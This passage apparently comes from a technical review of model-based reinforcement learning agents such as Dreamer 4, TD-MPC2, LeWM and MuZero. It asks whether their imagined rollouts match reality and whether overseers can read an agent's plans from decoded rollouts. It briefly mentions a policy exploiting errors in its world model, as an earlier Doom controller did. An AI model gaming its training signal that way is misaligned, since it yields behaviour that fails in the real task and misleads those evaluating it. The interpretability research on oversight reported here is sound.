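Several choices keep the rollouts from becoming too favourable. The researchers train the policy on recordings in which players complete a task, but they train the dynamics model on an unselected sample, because a model trained mostly on successes would predict success too often. They also prevent the task description from directly influencing the predicted frames, since the model could otherwise learn to predict a diamond just because the task is to find one. During the third phase, a penalty keeps the policy close to a frozen copy that imitates human players, which makes it less likely to reach situations where the model is unreliable.

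In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds, in 29% of games and obtained a diamond in 0.7%. The best competitor without a world model made the pickaxe in 11%. Agents trained on imagined rollouts consistently did better than the version that only imitated players, especially on the hardest steps. The policy can't have learned mainly to exploit errors in the model, as the Doom controller did, because its scores in the real game would then have fallen.

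The researchers also had a person play inside the model with a mouse and keyboard, on 16 tasks such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat. This tests the model's predictions for actions that nobody recorded, which replayed video can't do. The player completed 14 of the tasks in Dreamer 4's model, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model, and none in the small version. After the player placed a few blocks, Oasis quickly filled in large structures that the player hadn't built. A plausible reason is that players in recorded games usually turn a few blocks into a building. An overseer who saw such a structure in an agent's rollout might wrongly conclude that the agent was planning to build it.

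Dreamer 4's memory covers 9.6 seconds, so in its rollouts a place that has been out of view for longer may look different when the player returns. Inventory items are also sometimes unclear or change over time, so a decoded frame is poor evidence of what the agent expects to be carrying.

The pictures are also less directly connected to the policy than in DreamerV3, where the decoder and the policy both receive h and z. Dreamer 4's decoder receives only the tokenizer's vectors, while its policy receives activations from inside the transformer, which also depend on earlier frames, actions and the task. The vectors that the decoder turns into a picture can therefore lack information that affects the next action.

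### Prediction without a prediction loss

All these agents learned to predict because their designers penalized wrong predictions. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) left that penalty out in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead* to see whether prediction would emerge because it was useful. In their method, called observational dropout, the agent receives the real observation with probability p at each step. Otherwise it receives the output of a network M, computed from the agent's previous input and last action. The policy is not told which of the two it received. Training adjusts M and the policy together to increase the real reward, and never compares M's output with the observation it replaces.

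They begin with a case in which even a badly wrong model is good enough. A cart has to keep a pole balanced by moving underneath it. Near the upright position, the pole's angle θ obeys

θ̈ = (g/L + u₁/ML) θ + (u₂/ML) θ̇

where θ̇ and θ̈ are the angle's speed and acceleration, g is gravity, L is the pole's length, M here is the cart's mass, and u₁ and u₂ are the controller's settings. The pole returns to upright whenever both coefficients are negative. Many pairs of settings achieve this, so a controller tuned on a model with the wrong length or mass will often work on the real pole. A successful policy is therefore weak evidence that its world model is accurate, and the easier the task, the weaker the evidence.

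Swinging a hanging pole up and balancing it is harder. The agent could still do this when it saw 10% of real frames, and with 5% it succeeded about half the time. To find out what M had learned, Freeman and colleagues trained new policies entirely inside it and tested them on the real system. The best models came from agents that had seen roughly 3–5% of frames. In one of these models, the pole came to rest at a slant instead of upright. A policy trained in that model swung the real pole up, balanced it for a while and then let it fall.

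The error makes sense because the agent needed M for the swing-up but could keep the pole balanced with only an occasional real observation. M therefore captured the swing-up much better than the balance point. M even worked better for training new policies than a network of the same size trained explicitly to predict, though this advantage disappeared when the researchers made the explicit predictor ten times wider. Agents that saw most frames did not need a predictor and did not develop one.

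In a car-racing game, the agent could still drive with 70% of the frames withheld. Because M worked on compressed images, a decoder could turn its output into pictures to compare with the frames the agent had missed. M predicted small movements of the car and some upcoming curves. It also predicted a turn that didn't exist, until a real frame corrected it, and it tended to ignore the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view. The researchers froze M and trained a linear controller on its hidden layer alone. On average, this worked best with models from agents that had seen about 40% of the frames. The best such controllers averaged around 800 points, enough to get round the track with occasional errors.

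Accuracy is easier to judge in the third test, because the correct prediction is mostly known in advance. The agent moves around a grid, collecting apples and avoiding fires, and sees only a small patch around it. When it moves right, everything in the patch should shift one column to the left. Freeman and colleagues measured how well M's output correlated with the real next patch. A typical convolutional M, which applies the same calculation at every position, reliably predicted the effects of moving down and right but not of moving in the other directions. The agent still performed well.

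Agents with a fully connected M, which has no such built-in structure, scored somewhat lower, but their outputs showed no recognizable relation to the grid. Freeman and colleagues suggest that the policy uses these outputs as a recurrent network uses its memory. Some of the performance may instead come from the real observations the agent still received. But if their explanation is right, the generated observations affect the agent's actions without depicting any future, and drawing them as a grid of apples and fires would mislead viewers.

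## DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM compared with a simulator

Published comparisons of the Dreamer agents' imagined rollouts with what really happened are mostly short video sequences that readers have to judge by eye. In October 2026, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured the difference for DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, using tasks so simple that a simulator gives the exact physical state at every moment. Two of the three agents earned high rewards from images even though their rollouts went badly wrong within a fraction of a second.

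### When a world model counts as faithful

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a latent world model faithful if it meets two conditions. The first, dynamics equivariance, is that the model satisfies their equation for comparing predictions with encoded states. The second is that the map from true states to latent states is injective, meaning that no two true states share a latent vector.

Latent rollout consistency measures how well a model meets the equivariance condition. The model encodes the start of each test episode e, receives the recorded actions, and predicts H steps ahead. Write zₑⱼ for coordinate j of the encoded state at that step, ẑₑⱼ for the same coordinate of the imagined state, and z̄ⱼ for the average of zₑⱼ over all episodes. Then

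Vⱼ = Σₑ (zₑⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σₑ (zₑⱼ − ẑₑⱼ)² / Vⱼ

LRC(H) = Σⱼ Vⱼ R²ⱼ / Σⱼ Vⱼ = 1 − Σⱼ Σₑ (zₑⱼ − ẑₑⱼ)² / Σⱼ Vⱼ

The score is 100% for a perfect rollout, 0% for a model that always predicts the average, and negative for a worse model.

A high LRC is not enough, because an encoder can achieve it by dropping whatever is hard to predict. For example, if an arm has to reach a target that stays still throughout an episode, an encoder that stores only the target's position has an LRC of 100% at every horizon, although the latent state contains nothing about the arm. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore also train probes to recover each physical quantity from the latent state. Good decoding supports the injectivity condition but can't prove it.

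This kind of partial collapse also happens in practice. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes one model trained on images of a cart and pole that reached a one-second LRC of 89%. A probe on that model's latent vectors explained only 39% of the variance in the physical state.

### Three agents and three tasks

The agents differ in what shapes their latent states. DreamerV3 learns from image reconstruction and rewards. TD-MPC2 learns to predict rewards, values and its own next latent state, without a decoder. LeWM (LeWorldModel) learns to predict the next latent vector, with a penalty that keeps the vectors spread out so they don't collapse. It isn't trained to reconstruct images or predict rewards, and it gets a planner only after training.

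In Pendulum, the agent swings a pole upright and balances it. CartPole is the same problem with the pole on a cart that the agent pushes along a rail. In Reacher, the agent moves the fingertip of a two-jointed arm to a target. The full physical state takes only three numbers in Pendulum, five in CartPole and six in Reacher. Pendulum and CartPole keep moving when the agent does nothing, whereas Reacher's arm stays still if it starts at rest.

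Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained two versions of each agent on each task, one given the physical state directly and one given images, with four random seeds per version. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 trained for up to a million steps. LeWM learned from 2,000 recorded episodes per task, half with random actions and half with actions from a trained TD-MPC2 agent. For each task, the test set was another 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with random actions chosen to cover a wide range of positions and speeds.

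LeWM has no policy, so the researchers added a planner to choose actions. The planner imagines many action sequences, uses a probe to convert the predicted latent vectors into physical states, and picks the sequence whose states stay closest to the goal. Because the probe helps determine which actions are chosen, its errors can lower the reward.

### Faults planted in a working planner

Before testing the agents, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider checked how their measures responded to known faults. They built a CartPole planner that used the true simulator instead of a learned model, so it had no faults at first, and then added noise in one place at a time.

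Adding noise to the predicted transitions made reward and LRC fall together, but probes still recovered the physical state perfectly because the noise did not affect the encoding. Probes alone would therefore have missed a fault that damaged the agent's planning.

They repeated this after scrambling the state's coordinates with an invertible nonlinear function. A linear probe now did badly even without noise, since it can't undo a nonlinear function, while a nonlinear probe still recovered the whole state. Reward again followed LRC. A researcher who relied on the linear probe would have concluded that the state was missing when it was only encoded nonlinearly.

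The result changed when the transitions were exact but the encoder was noisy. LRC collapsed because a small error in the starting state grows over a 30-step rollout. Reward could still stay high, because the planner observes the cart again after every decision and starts each plan from a new estimate, so old errors don't accumulate. LRC can therefore fall sharply because of a fault that does the agent little harm.

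### CartPole from states and from images

The table gives each agent's 10-step (0.2-second) LRC on CartPole and a probe's error in recovering the cart's and pole's velocities. A probe trained on shuffled answers has a velocity error of 100%. In the lower rows, the encoder also received the true velocities.

| Encoder's input | DreamerV3: LRC | velocity error | TD-MPC2: LRC | velocity error | LeWM: LRC | velocity error |
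|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical state | 95.2% | 2.3% | 97.4% | 1.2% | 100.0% | 0.7% |
| Images | 63.8% | 9.5% | 29.6% | 11.5% | 96.7% | 10.2% |
| Images and velocity | 37.9% | 8.1% | 80.8% | 1.9% | 99.6% | 1.3% |
| One image | – | – | 27.7% | 130.6% | 79.4% | 130.4% |
| One image and velocity | – | – | 79.5% | 1.8% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

TD-MPC2 and LeWM normally receive three images at once. DreamerV3 always receives one image per step and relies on its memory for information from earlier steps, so it has no separate one-image version.

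With images, TD-MPC2's rollouts explain less than a third of the variance after ten steps, while LeWM's explain nearly all of it. But TD-MPC2 earned more reward than LeWM, which earned 151 from images, compared with 757 from the physical state. Schmidt and colleagues later evaluated image versions of all three agents separately, along with their own model, world2vec, on a scale with a maximum of 1,000. The LRC column is an average over the three tasks.

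| Agent, trained on images | LRC at one second | Pendulum | Reacher | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 52.3% | 668 | 792 | 899 |
| TD-MPC2 | 15.5% | 911 | 744 | 894 |
| LeWM | 0.0% | 5 | 69 | 171 |
| world2vec (contrastive version) | 97.7% | 826 | 895 | 232 |

LeWM's score fell from 96.7% to 0.0% between two different tests. The 0.0% is for one second, which in CartPole is 50 steps instead of 10, and it includes the other two tasks. Schmidt and colleagues also mostly trained LeWM on random play without the expert episodes. Even so, a very good score at 0.2 seconds is little evidence of how well a model will predict the next second.

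The contrast was sharpest among the agents that received one image and the velocities. TD-MPC2 had a 30-step LRC of 5.0% and earned a reward of 865, while LeWM had a 30-step LRC of 94.4% and earned 195. TD-MPC2 could therefore balance the pole even though decoding its imagined state 30 steps ahead would reveal almost nothing about where the pole was going to be. When TD-MPC2 received the physical state instead, its 30-step LRC was 83.4%, but its reward was only 13 points higher.

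The abstract's claim that none of the agents solves its task by modelling the dynamics faithfully is too strong. With the physical state as input, LeWM's LRC was still 99.9% at 30 steps, a probe recovered velocity with an error below 1%, and the planner scored 757. This version is the researchers' own adaptation of LeWM, but it appears to succeed because its predictions are accurate. The claim fits the agents trained on images much better.

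### Missing velocity and awkward coordinates

Images make prediction much harder partly because an agent has to work out speed by comparing frames. The probes suggest that the agents do this imperfectly. Across the tasks, the probes recovered positions with errors of 0–7% in most conditions and velocities with errors of 3–22%. Velocity errors were much larger for agents trained on images than for those trained on states. Prediction errors were also largest where the cart or pole moved fastest.

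To test whether missing velocity was the cause, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the image versions with the true velocities as an extra input. The encoder received them at the start of a rollout, and the dynamics model then continued without them. TD-MPC2's 10-step LRC rose from 29.6% to 80.8%, so missing velocity explains most of its gap at that horizon. It doesn't explain the gap at 30 steps, where the one-image version started with a velocity accurate to within 2% and its LRC still fell to 5.0%.

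When DreamerV3 received the velocities, its 10-step LRC fell from 63.8% to 37.9% and its reward also fell, although the paper's text describes the velocities as having no effect. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the mismatch between DreamerV3's two distributions is partly responsible, since the velocities reach the posterior, which encodes observations, but not the prior, which generates imagined rollouts. The probe's velocity error barely changed, so the experiment provides little evidence about what DreamerV3 would do if its latent state contained accurate velocities.

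Better velocity information also did little for LeWM's reward, which rose only from 151 to 178. The researchers' explanation is that swinging the pole up takes much longer than the 30 steps over which LeWM predicts well. The planner may also contribute. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, by Vesessook and Yang, examines planners that optimise a long sequence of actions but carry out only the beginning before replanning. Scoring such a plan by its final predicted state can make a good model look bad, because the agent replans before reaching that state. But Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced final-state scoring with a cost summed over the whole plan, and they reported the best of several planners. The same approach earned 757 when planning from the physical state. Plan scoring may therefore explain some of LeWM's low reward, but probably not most of it.

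The researchers then gave the agents the full physical state of CartPole, including velocities, after passing it through zero to three layers of a fixed scrambling function. Because the function was invertible, no information needed to predict the future was missing. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer and failed with two or more. Its LRC fell along with its reward, and its decoded rollouts went wrong early.

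The paper describes the nonlinear step as coming between layers, so a single layer only forms weighted sums of the five numbers. LeWM therefore failed as soon as the scrambling was nonlinear. This failure came with a small loss of precision in the latent state, as the probe's position error rose from about 0.5% with one layer to above 1.5% with two. With ordinary images the error was slightly above 1%, which would look like an excellent readout to most people, but LeWM still couldn't control the cart.

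Schmidt and colleagues used these results to guide the design of world2vec. Its dynamics model predicts the rate at which the latent state changes, rather than the next latent state, and it trains on rollouts of up to 40 steps, whereas LeWM trains on single steps. In one version, lengthening the training rollouts from one step to 20 raised the one-second LRC on CartPole from 0.0% to 86.4%. This suggests that long rollouts are poor at least partly because the training methods never penalise the growth of errors.

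### What a low score means

LRC sums squared errors over every latent coordinate, including those the policy doesn't respond to, so it penalises errors that don't matter to the task. DreamerV3's latent state had 1,536 coordinates in this study and is also used to reconstruct the whole image, so errors about scenery lower its LRC without reducing its reward. LRC also gives little weight to errors in coordinates with low variance, even when they matter to the task. If velocity made up only 2% of the latent variance, a model that failed to predict it at all could still reach an LRC of 98%.

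The score also depends on the scale of each latent coordinate, which is arbitrary. If a latent state has two coordinates with equal variance, and the model predicts one perfectly and the other no better than by guessing its mean, LRC is 50%. Multiplying the well-predicted coordinate by 3 throughout the model increases its variance ninefold and raises LRC to 90%, although the model contains the same information and makes the same predictions. Comparing one agent at two horizons is therefore safer than comparing TD-MPC2's 512 coordinates with LeWM's 192.

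Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider deliberately made their standard independent of the task, so that a faithful model could serve any task in the same environment. That suits a general-purpose simulator, but to explain an agent's choices, it would be better to score only the directions in latent space that change the policy's output. They don't report such a score. They do provide some evidence that the errors matter. They used probes to decode the pole's angle, on which the reward depends, from the imagined states. In all three agents trained on images, the decoded angle drifted away from the real one within 30 steps. The probes were trained on encoded states and may misread imagined ones, but LRC, which compares the vectors without a probe, also deteriorates.

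The evaluation horizon may be a better reason than irrelevant detail to discount TD-MPC2's LRC scores. With its default settings, TD-MPC2 searches only three steps ahead and uses a value network to estimate the return after that. An LRC at 10 or 30 steps therefore tests predictions that TD-MPC2 doesn't use when it chooses an action. DreamerV3's policy learns from rollouts of about 15 steps, so the 10-step score covers predictions it uses, but the 30-step score extends beyond them. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say that some rollouts are already inaccurate after a few steps, so the horizon can't account for all of the error. Still, an overseer who wants to know what TD-MPC2 is acting on should decode only the first three steps.

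The test episodes may also favour LeWM because they come from the same kind of random play as half of its training data. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own behaviour, which was presumably mostly balancing once they had become good at it. Unfamiliar movements can't be the main problem for their dynamics models, since both agents scored above 95% on the same type of episode when given the physical state, but an image encoder might work less well on unfamiliar scenes.

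DreamerV3's rollouts are random, so Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider start 500 of them from the same encoded state, feed in the same recorded actions, and average the 500 predicted vectors at each step. They then compare that average with the encoded state at that step. Averaging favors DreamerV3. Suppose a share u of the variance can't be predicted from what the model has seen. A perfect model then scores 1 − u with its average prediction but only 1 − 2u with a single rollout, because the real outcome and the sampled one vary independently. If the outcome depends entirely on a coin toss, u is 1, so the average scores 0% and a single rollout scores −100%.

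The tasks are deterministic, but an agent that is unsure of the pole's velocity will still imagine different futures. If the pole falls left in half of them and right in the other half, the average vector matches neither, and a decoder might draw a pole that doesn't fall at all. DreamerV3's 63.8% is therefore a score for the average of its predictions, and a single decoded rollout will often be further from the truth. The researchers also scored whichever of the 500 rollouts best matched reality, but they treat that as an upper limit, since nobody could pick it out before knowing the outcome. Schmidt and colleagues point out that even a perfect model can't reach 100% in random environments.

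World2vec shows most clearly that a high LRC doesn't guarantee success. On CartPole images, its contrastive version reached a one-second LRC of about 95% but a reward of only 232. When it received physical states scrambled by five layers instead, its LRC fell to a little above 75%, but its reward was still about 700. Because LRC is prone to collapse, Schmidt and colleagues also checked whether the prediction is closer to the correct encoded future than to 512 wrong ones. This score was 39% from images and 35–50% from the five-layer states, so it doesn't separate the two cases either. Neither score isolates what the planner lacks when it works from images.

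Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three agents on simple, deterministic, continuous tasks, and they leave open whether their findings extend to environments that are random, partly hidden, discrete or much larger. Simple tasks are enough for their purpose, which is to give counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. An agent that can't predict the motion of a pole on a cart gives no reason for confidence in its predictions of traffic, though other agents may well do better than these three.

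### Whether the policy or value network knows more

TD-MPC2 can balance a pole that its dynamics model can't predict. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that its policy and value networks may contain predictive knowledge that compensates for the model's errors. LeWM has no such networks, which would explain why it fails when its rollouts are inaccurate. If this explanation is right, decoding the rollouts shows only part of what the agent represents about its environment, and possibly the less accurate part.

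They don't test this, and their noisy-encoder experiment shows that the gap can arise without it. The planner had no policy or value network, yet it kept a high reward while LRC collapsed, because it kept observing and replanning. TD-MPC2 also observes the pole at every step. However, two mathematical results show that an agent's choices or values can contain knowledge of the dynamics even if no part of the agent was built to predict.

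In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. They give the agent goals that it can satisfy in either of two ways. Their example is a robot that has to repair a machine or find an engineer. A competent robot will pick whichever is more likely to work, so its choice indicates which probability is higher. To estimate how often a push moves a cart to a certain place, one could ask the agent to make that happen either at most k times in n attempts or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent switches options gives an estimate of the probability.

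The theorem needs several assumptions. The environment must have finitely many states, fixed transition probabilities, at least two actions, and a route from every state to every other. The agent observes the full state and acts deterministically. For every goal made of up to n steps in sequence, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. If P is the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate, then

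|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 for an agent with δ = 0.1 on goals of up to 101 steps, and at most 0.071 for an agent with δ = 0.9 on goals of up to 1,001 steps. So even an unreliable agent must contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. Rare events are an exception. With δ = 0.1 and 101 steps, the error for a transition with a probability of 0.001 can be nearly five times that probability, so the agent may know nothing about an unlikely accident.

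Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent pursuing only immediate outcomes need not contain a model. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no useful limits on the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends their theorem about agents that can pursue many different goals to cases where the agent sees only part of the state. But TD-MPC2 learned a single task in each environment, so we can't use the theorem to infer what its policy contains.

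Q-values offer another way in. A Q-value Q(s, a, g) is the total reward an agent expects, with later rewards discounted, if it takes action a in state s and then pursues goal g. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, start from the usual consistency condition for these values:

Q(s, a, g) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s′, g) + γV(s′, g)]

The sum runs over possible next states s′, r is the reward and V is the value of a state. Ordinary Q-learning looks for the Q that satisfies the equation in a given environment. Letcher and colleagues instead hold Q fixed and look for the transition probabilities P that satisfy it, which they call P-learning.

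Suppose an action can lead to only two states, for which the bracket equals 1 and 0.5, and that the agent's Q-value is 0.8. The probability p of reaching the better state must satisfy p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.8, so p = 0.6. If the bracket were the same for both states, any p would fit, and determining p would require another goal for which the bracket differs between them. The same problem arises in a maze where value depends only on the distance to the exit. The agent's values show whether a step brings it closer, but not which of two equally distant squares it would land on.

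The number of goals needed depends on the environment:

| Environment | Goals that suffice for a unique model |
|---|---|
| Finite, deterministic | One, for almost any reward function |
| Finite, random | At least as many as there are states, for almost any reward functions |
| Continuous, deterministic | A large finite number for some smooth rewards; goals covering the whole state space for all-or-nothing rewards |
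| Continuous, random | A continuous range of goals, proved only for agents whose policy ignores the goal |

All these results require access to the Q-values, the policy and the reward function, and the agent must see the full state. Exact Q-values guarantee that the recovered model matches the real environment. Letcher and colleagues also cover approximate Q-values in finite environments. If such an environment is deterministic, the recovered model is still exact when the errors in the Q-values are small enough. If it is random, the theorem bounds the model's error.

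The experimental results were better than the theory guarantees. The team trained an agent on a version of Reacher with only four goals, all fingertip positions. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalised squared error of 0.57, but the error of the recovered dynamics was only 0.00012. Because an arm moves little in one step, a model that predicted no change might also have a low error. Stronger evidence is that policies trained entirely inside the recovered model were nearly optimal in the real environment on goals the agent had never practised, including reaching a particular joint velocity.

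As with the decoders for the Game of Life networks, the extraction method might supply some of what it finds. Letcher and colleagues trained Reacher agents of many sizes and found that better agents almost always yielded more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error. The quality of the agent would hardly matter if the dynamics came from P-learning itself. Their experiment in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, is harder to interpret. They trained one agent on positions and another on velocities, and the two recovered models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They conclude that agents with different goals can contain nearly the same model. But the two models also share errors, some of which may come from the extraction method or the network design instead of from either agent.

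P-learning could test the suggestion about TD-MPC2 directly, because TD-MPC2 has a Q-value network. A researcher could recover the dynamics from this network and check whether they predict the pole better than TD-MPC2's own dynamics model does. The theorems don't cover this case, because TD-MPC2 learned one reward function for a continuous task and sees images instead of the full state. Success would show only that the Q-values contain enough information to reconstruct the dynamics. Because P-learning does the reconstruction, TD-MPC2 may never have computed any of the intermediate states in a rollout of the recovered model.

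## MuZero: a model trained to predict value, not pictures

P-learning reconstructs an environment's dynamics from a trained agent's values. MuZero, a game-playing agent developed at DeepMind, uses values during training, when its dynamics model learns only by predicting rewards, values and action choices. This training doesn't require an imagined state to match an image, or even the state the agent would encode if it got there. Yet MuZero searches through imagined rollouts before every move, so they can directly affect what it does.

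### Three functions and a tree search

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, build the agent from three functions and train them together:

representation: z⁰ = h(o₁, …, oₜ)

dynamics: rᵏ, zᵏ = g(zᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)

prediction: pᵏ, vᵏ = f(zᵏ)

The representation function h is the encoder, and g is the dynamics model, which here also predicts the reward. The prediction function f combines a policy network, which outputs p, a probability for each next action, with a value network, which outputs v. The superscript k counts imagined steps, so z⁰ is an encoded state and the states from z¹ onward are imagined.

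MuZero's predecessor, AlphaZero, used the real rules of the game to work out each next position. MuZero uses g instead. Both agents choose moves by Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible futures one simulation at a time. A simulation has three stages:

1. Starting from the encoded state, the search moves down the tree until it reaches an action it has not yet tried. At each latent state z it takes the action a with the highest score

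   Q(z, a) + c · P(z, a) · √N(z) / (1 + N(z, a))

2. The dynamics function computes the latent state that follows the untried action, and the prediction function estimates that state's policy and value.
3. The search adds the predicted rewards on the path to this value estimate, discounting later amounts, and uses the total to update the average return of every action on the path.

Q is the average return so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. P, the policy prior, is the probability that f assigns to the action. N(z) is the number of times the search has tried any action from z, N(z, a) is the number of times it has tried this one, and c stays close to 1.25. The second term is therefore larger for actions that have a high prior and that the search has rarely tried. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari video game, MuZero picks its real action according to how often the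 search tried each one, so no single imagined rollout determines the move.

For training, MuZero takes a stretch of a recorded game, encodes its first moment and feeds the next five real actions through g. The loss is

L = Σₖ [ℓʳ(uₜ₊ₖ, rᵏ) + ℓᵛ(Gₜ₊ₖ, vᵏ) + ℓᵖ(πₜ₊ₖ, pᵏ)]

plus a penalty on large network weights. Each ℓ measures the mismatch between a target and a prediction. The reward target u is what the agent really received. The value target G is the final result in a board game, or in Atari the next few rewards plus the search's own value estimate. The policy target π is the share of simulations that went to each action when MuZero searched from that position.

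None of these terms compares zᵏ with an image or an encoded state. The dynamics function learns only through the rewards, values and policies that its outputs lead to. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, a 2026 mathematical study of simplified MuZero-style learning, counts this among the method's defining features. Schrittwieser and colleagues write that the agent is free to "invent, internally, the rules or dynamics that lead to most accurate planning". MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go without knowing the rules, and set a new record for average score on 57 Atari games.

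### Value equivalence

Two papers by overlapping teams work out how far such invented dynamics may depart from the real ones. Both use the Bellman operator, which takes a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, and computes

T_π[v](s) = E[r(s, a) + γv(s′)]

Here π picks the action a, and the model supplies the reward r and the next state s′. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if this calculation gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. Enlarging the sets rules out more models, until only a perfect model of the environment remains.

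Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, ask for less. They require only that each policy has the same value in the model as in the environment:

ṽ_π(s) = v_π(s)

Many different models can meet this condition even when the set includes every possible policy, and planning in any of them still produces an optimal policy for the real environment. A model can therefore treat in any way the things that don't affect value, such as the background of an image.

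In an invented example, an agent starts each episode in a red room or a blue room, equally often. In both rooms, opening the left door earns 1 point, opening the right door earns nothing, and either action ends the episode. All the targets in MuZero's loss are the same for the two rooms, so h can give both the same latent state z without making any prediction worse. If it does, a decoder that receives only z has to draw the same picture for both rooms. A decoder trained to minimise squared error would draw a purple room, which the agent has never been in. A better decoder wouldn't help, because z doesn't record which room the agent is in.

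The predicted movements can be wrong too. Grimm and colleagues picked a random model that met their condition for a grid of four connected rooms and ran the best policy inside it. The imagined path contained many diagonal moves, which the real grid doesn't allow. The values were still correct because the errors balanced out. For example, if a real move leads to a square worth 0.5, a model can replace it with an even chance of reaching a square worth 0 or a square worth 1 without changing the policy's value. Anyone watching the decoded path would correctly conclude that the agent was badly wrong about how it moves, but the mistake would not affect its choices.

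MuZero's dynamics function is deterministic, so it predicts a single next state even when chance decides the outcome. If outcomes worth 0 and 1 are equally likely, an imagined state worth 0.5 gives the correct average value but corresponds to neither outcome.

Value equivalence permits all this but doesn't require it. The encoder could give the two rooms different latent states without penalty, so what MuZero learns is an empirical question. The theoretical guarantee is also weaker for MuZero than for an ideal learner. Using a simplified version of the algorithm, Grimm and colleagues show that reducing MuZero's loss limits the error in the value of one policy, the agent's own. Their guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. When they added a loss term that also covered the agent's past policies, the median Atari score improved slightly.

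### Two latent states for one situation

In *Visualizing MuZero Models*, De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues (2021) looked at what the latent states contain in a case small enough to plot. They trained MuZero on MountainCar, where the agent observes only the car's position and velocity, and gave it latent states of four numbers. They then projected these states onto three dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most.

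MuZero's encoded states largely preserved the grid of positions and velocities, but folded and stretched it so that situations with similar values lay close together. This is consistent with the example of the two rooms, because nearly any change in the car's position or speed affects how soon it reaches the top. A model of MountainCar could therefore leave out little without getting values wrong.

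De Vries and colleagues then traced one successful episode in two ways. For the first path, they encoded every real observation with h. For the second, they encoded only the first observation and applied g repeatedly with the recorded actions. The paths would coincide if imagined states matched encoded ones, but they separated, and the imagined path ran through a completely different region of the latent space. Repeated experiments gave the same result. The projection can't have caused the separation, because dropping a dimension can hide a gap between two paths but can't create one.

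A model like this would have a low LRC but could still predict well, because its prediction function can learn to give an encoded state and a quite different imagined state the same value and policy. De Vries and colleagues also tested agents that received real observations only at fixed intervals and relied on imagined states in between. Every version still solved MountainCar with one real observation every 10 steps, although training had unrolled the model for only three. This test used a single run of each version, but it suggests that the unfamiliar-looking states still led to the right actions.

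A post-hoc decoder trained on a MuZero agent's encoded states might produce nonsensical pictures of imagined states, so anyone who fits one should check it on those separately.

De Vries and colleagues propose two regularisers, which are extra loss terms that push the two kinds of latent state together:

contrastive: Σₖ ‖h(oₜ₊ₖ) − zᵏ‖²

decoding: Σₖ ‖oₜ₊ₖ − D(zᵏ)‖²

The contrastive term penalises the distance between each imagined state and the encoded state for the same moment. It adjusts only the imagined state, which guards against collapse. The decoding term trains a decoder D to recover the real observation from the imagined state, and the decoder's errors also train the dynamics function.

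Both terms brought the two paths closer together, especially the contrastive term. On MountainCar, both also sped up learning, though ordinary MuZero reached the same final score. One contrastive agent could still solve the task with up to 200 steps between real observations. On CartPole, neither term helped. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the extra signal matters most when rewards are rare, as in MountainCar, because rewards alone then give the model little to learn from.

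### Value predictions for likely and unlikely actions

Comparing latent states holds MuZero to a standard that its designers never set. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, which they revised in 2024, tested the model on values instead. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, 30 on Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to land, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For any sequence of H actions, they compared the discounted sum of the real rewards with the sum the model predicted:

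error = |Σₖ γᵏrₜ₊ₖ − Σₖ γᵏr̂ₜ₊ₖ|

where k runs from 0 to H − 1 and r̂ is the predicted reward. To evaluate a whole policy, they averaged the signed differences over the sequences that the policy would produce.

The first tests used each agent's own policy, which had generated its training data. Errors were close to zero over short horizons and grew steadily up to the longest horizon covered in training, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. MuZero's model is therefore not fully value equivalent even for the policy on which it should be most accurate.

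He and colleagues then tried every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole, and of four actions in the other two games. Cart Pole has two actions, so each starting state has 2⁸ = 256 sequences. In all three games, the less likely the agent was to carry out a sequence, the larger the model's error. They also used models saved at one stage of training to evaluate the same agent's policies from other stages. Each model was most accurate about the policy from its own stage, and in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander early models were badly wrong about the better policies that came later. The pattern was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because different policies earn much the same reward within five steps.

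This limits what planning can discover. To measure how much, He and colleagues made the search rely on the learned model alone. They replaced the value estimates at the ends of the tree with random rollouts inside the model and gave every action the same prior probability. The search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It had some success in Cart Pole, but much less than the same search using the true dynamics. When they restored the policy prior, planning improved on the policy network in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though again by much less than it did with the true dynamics. In Breakout it never beat the policy network.

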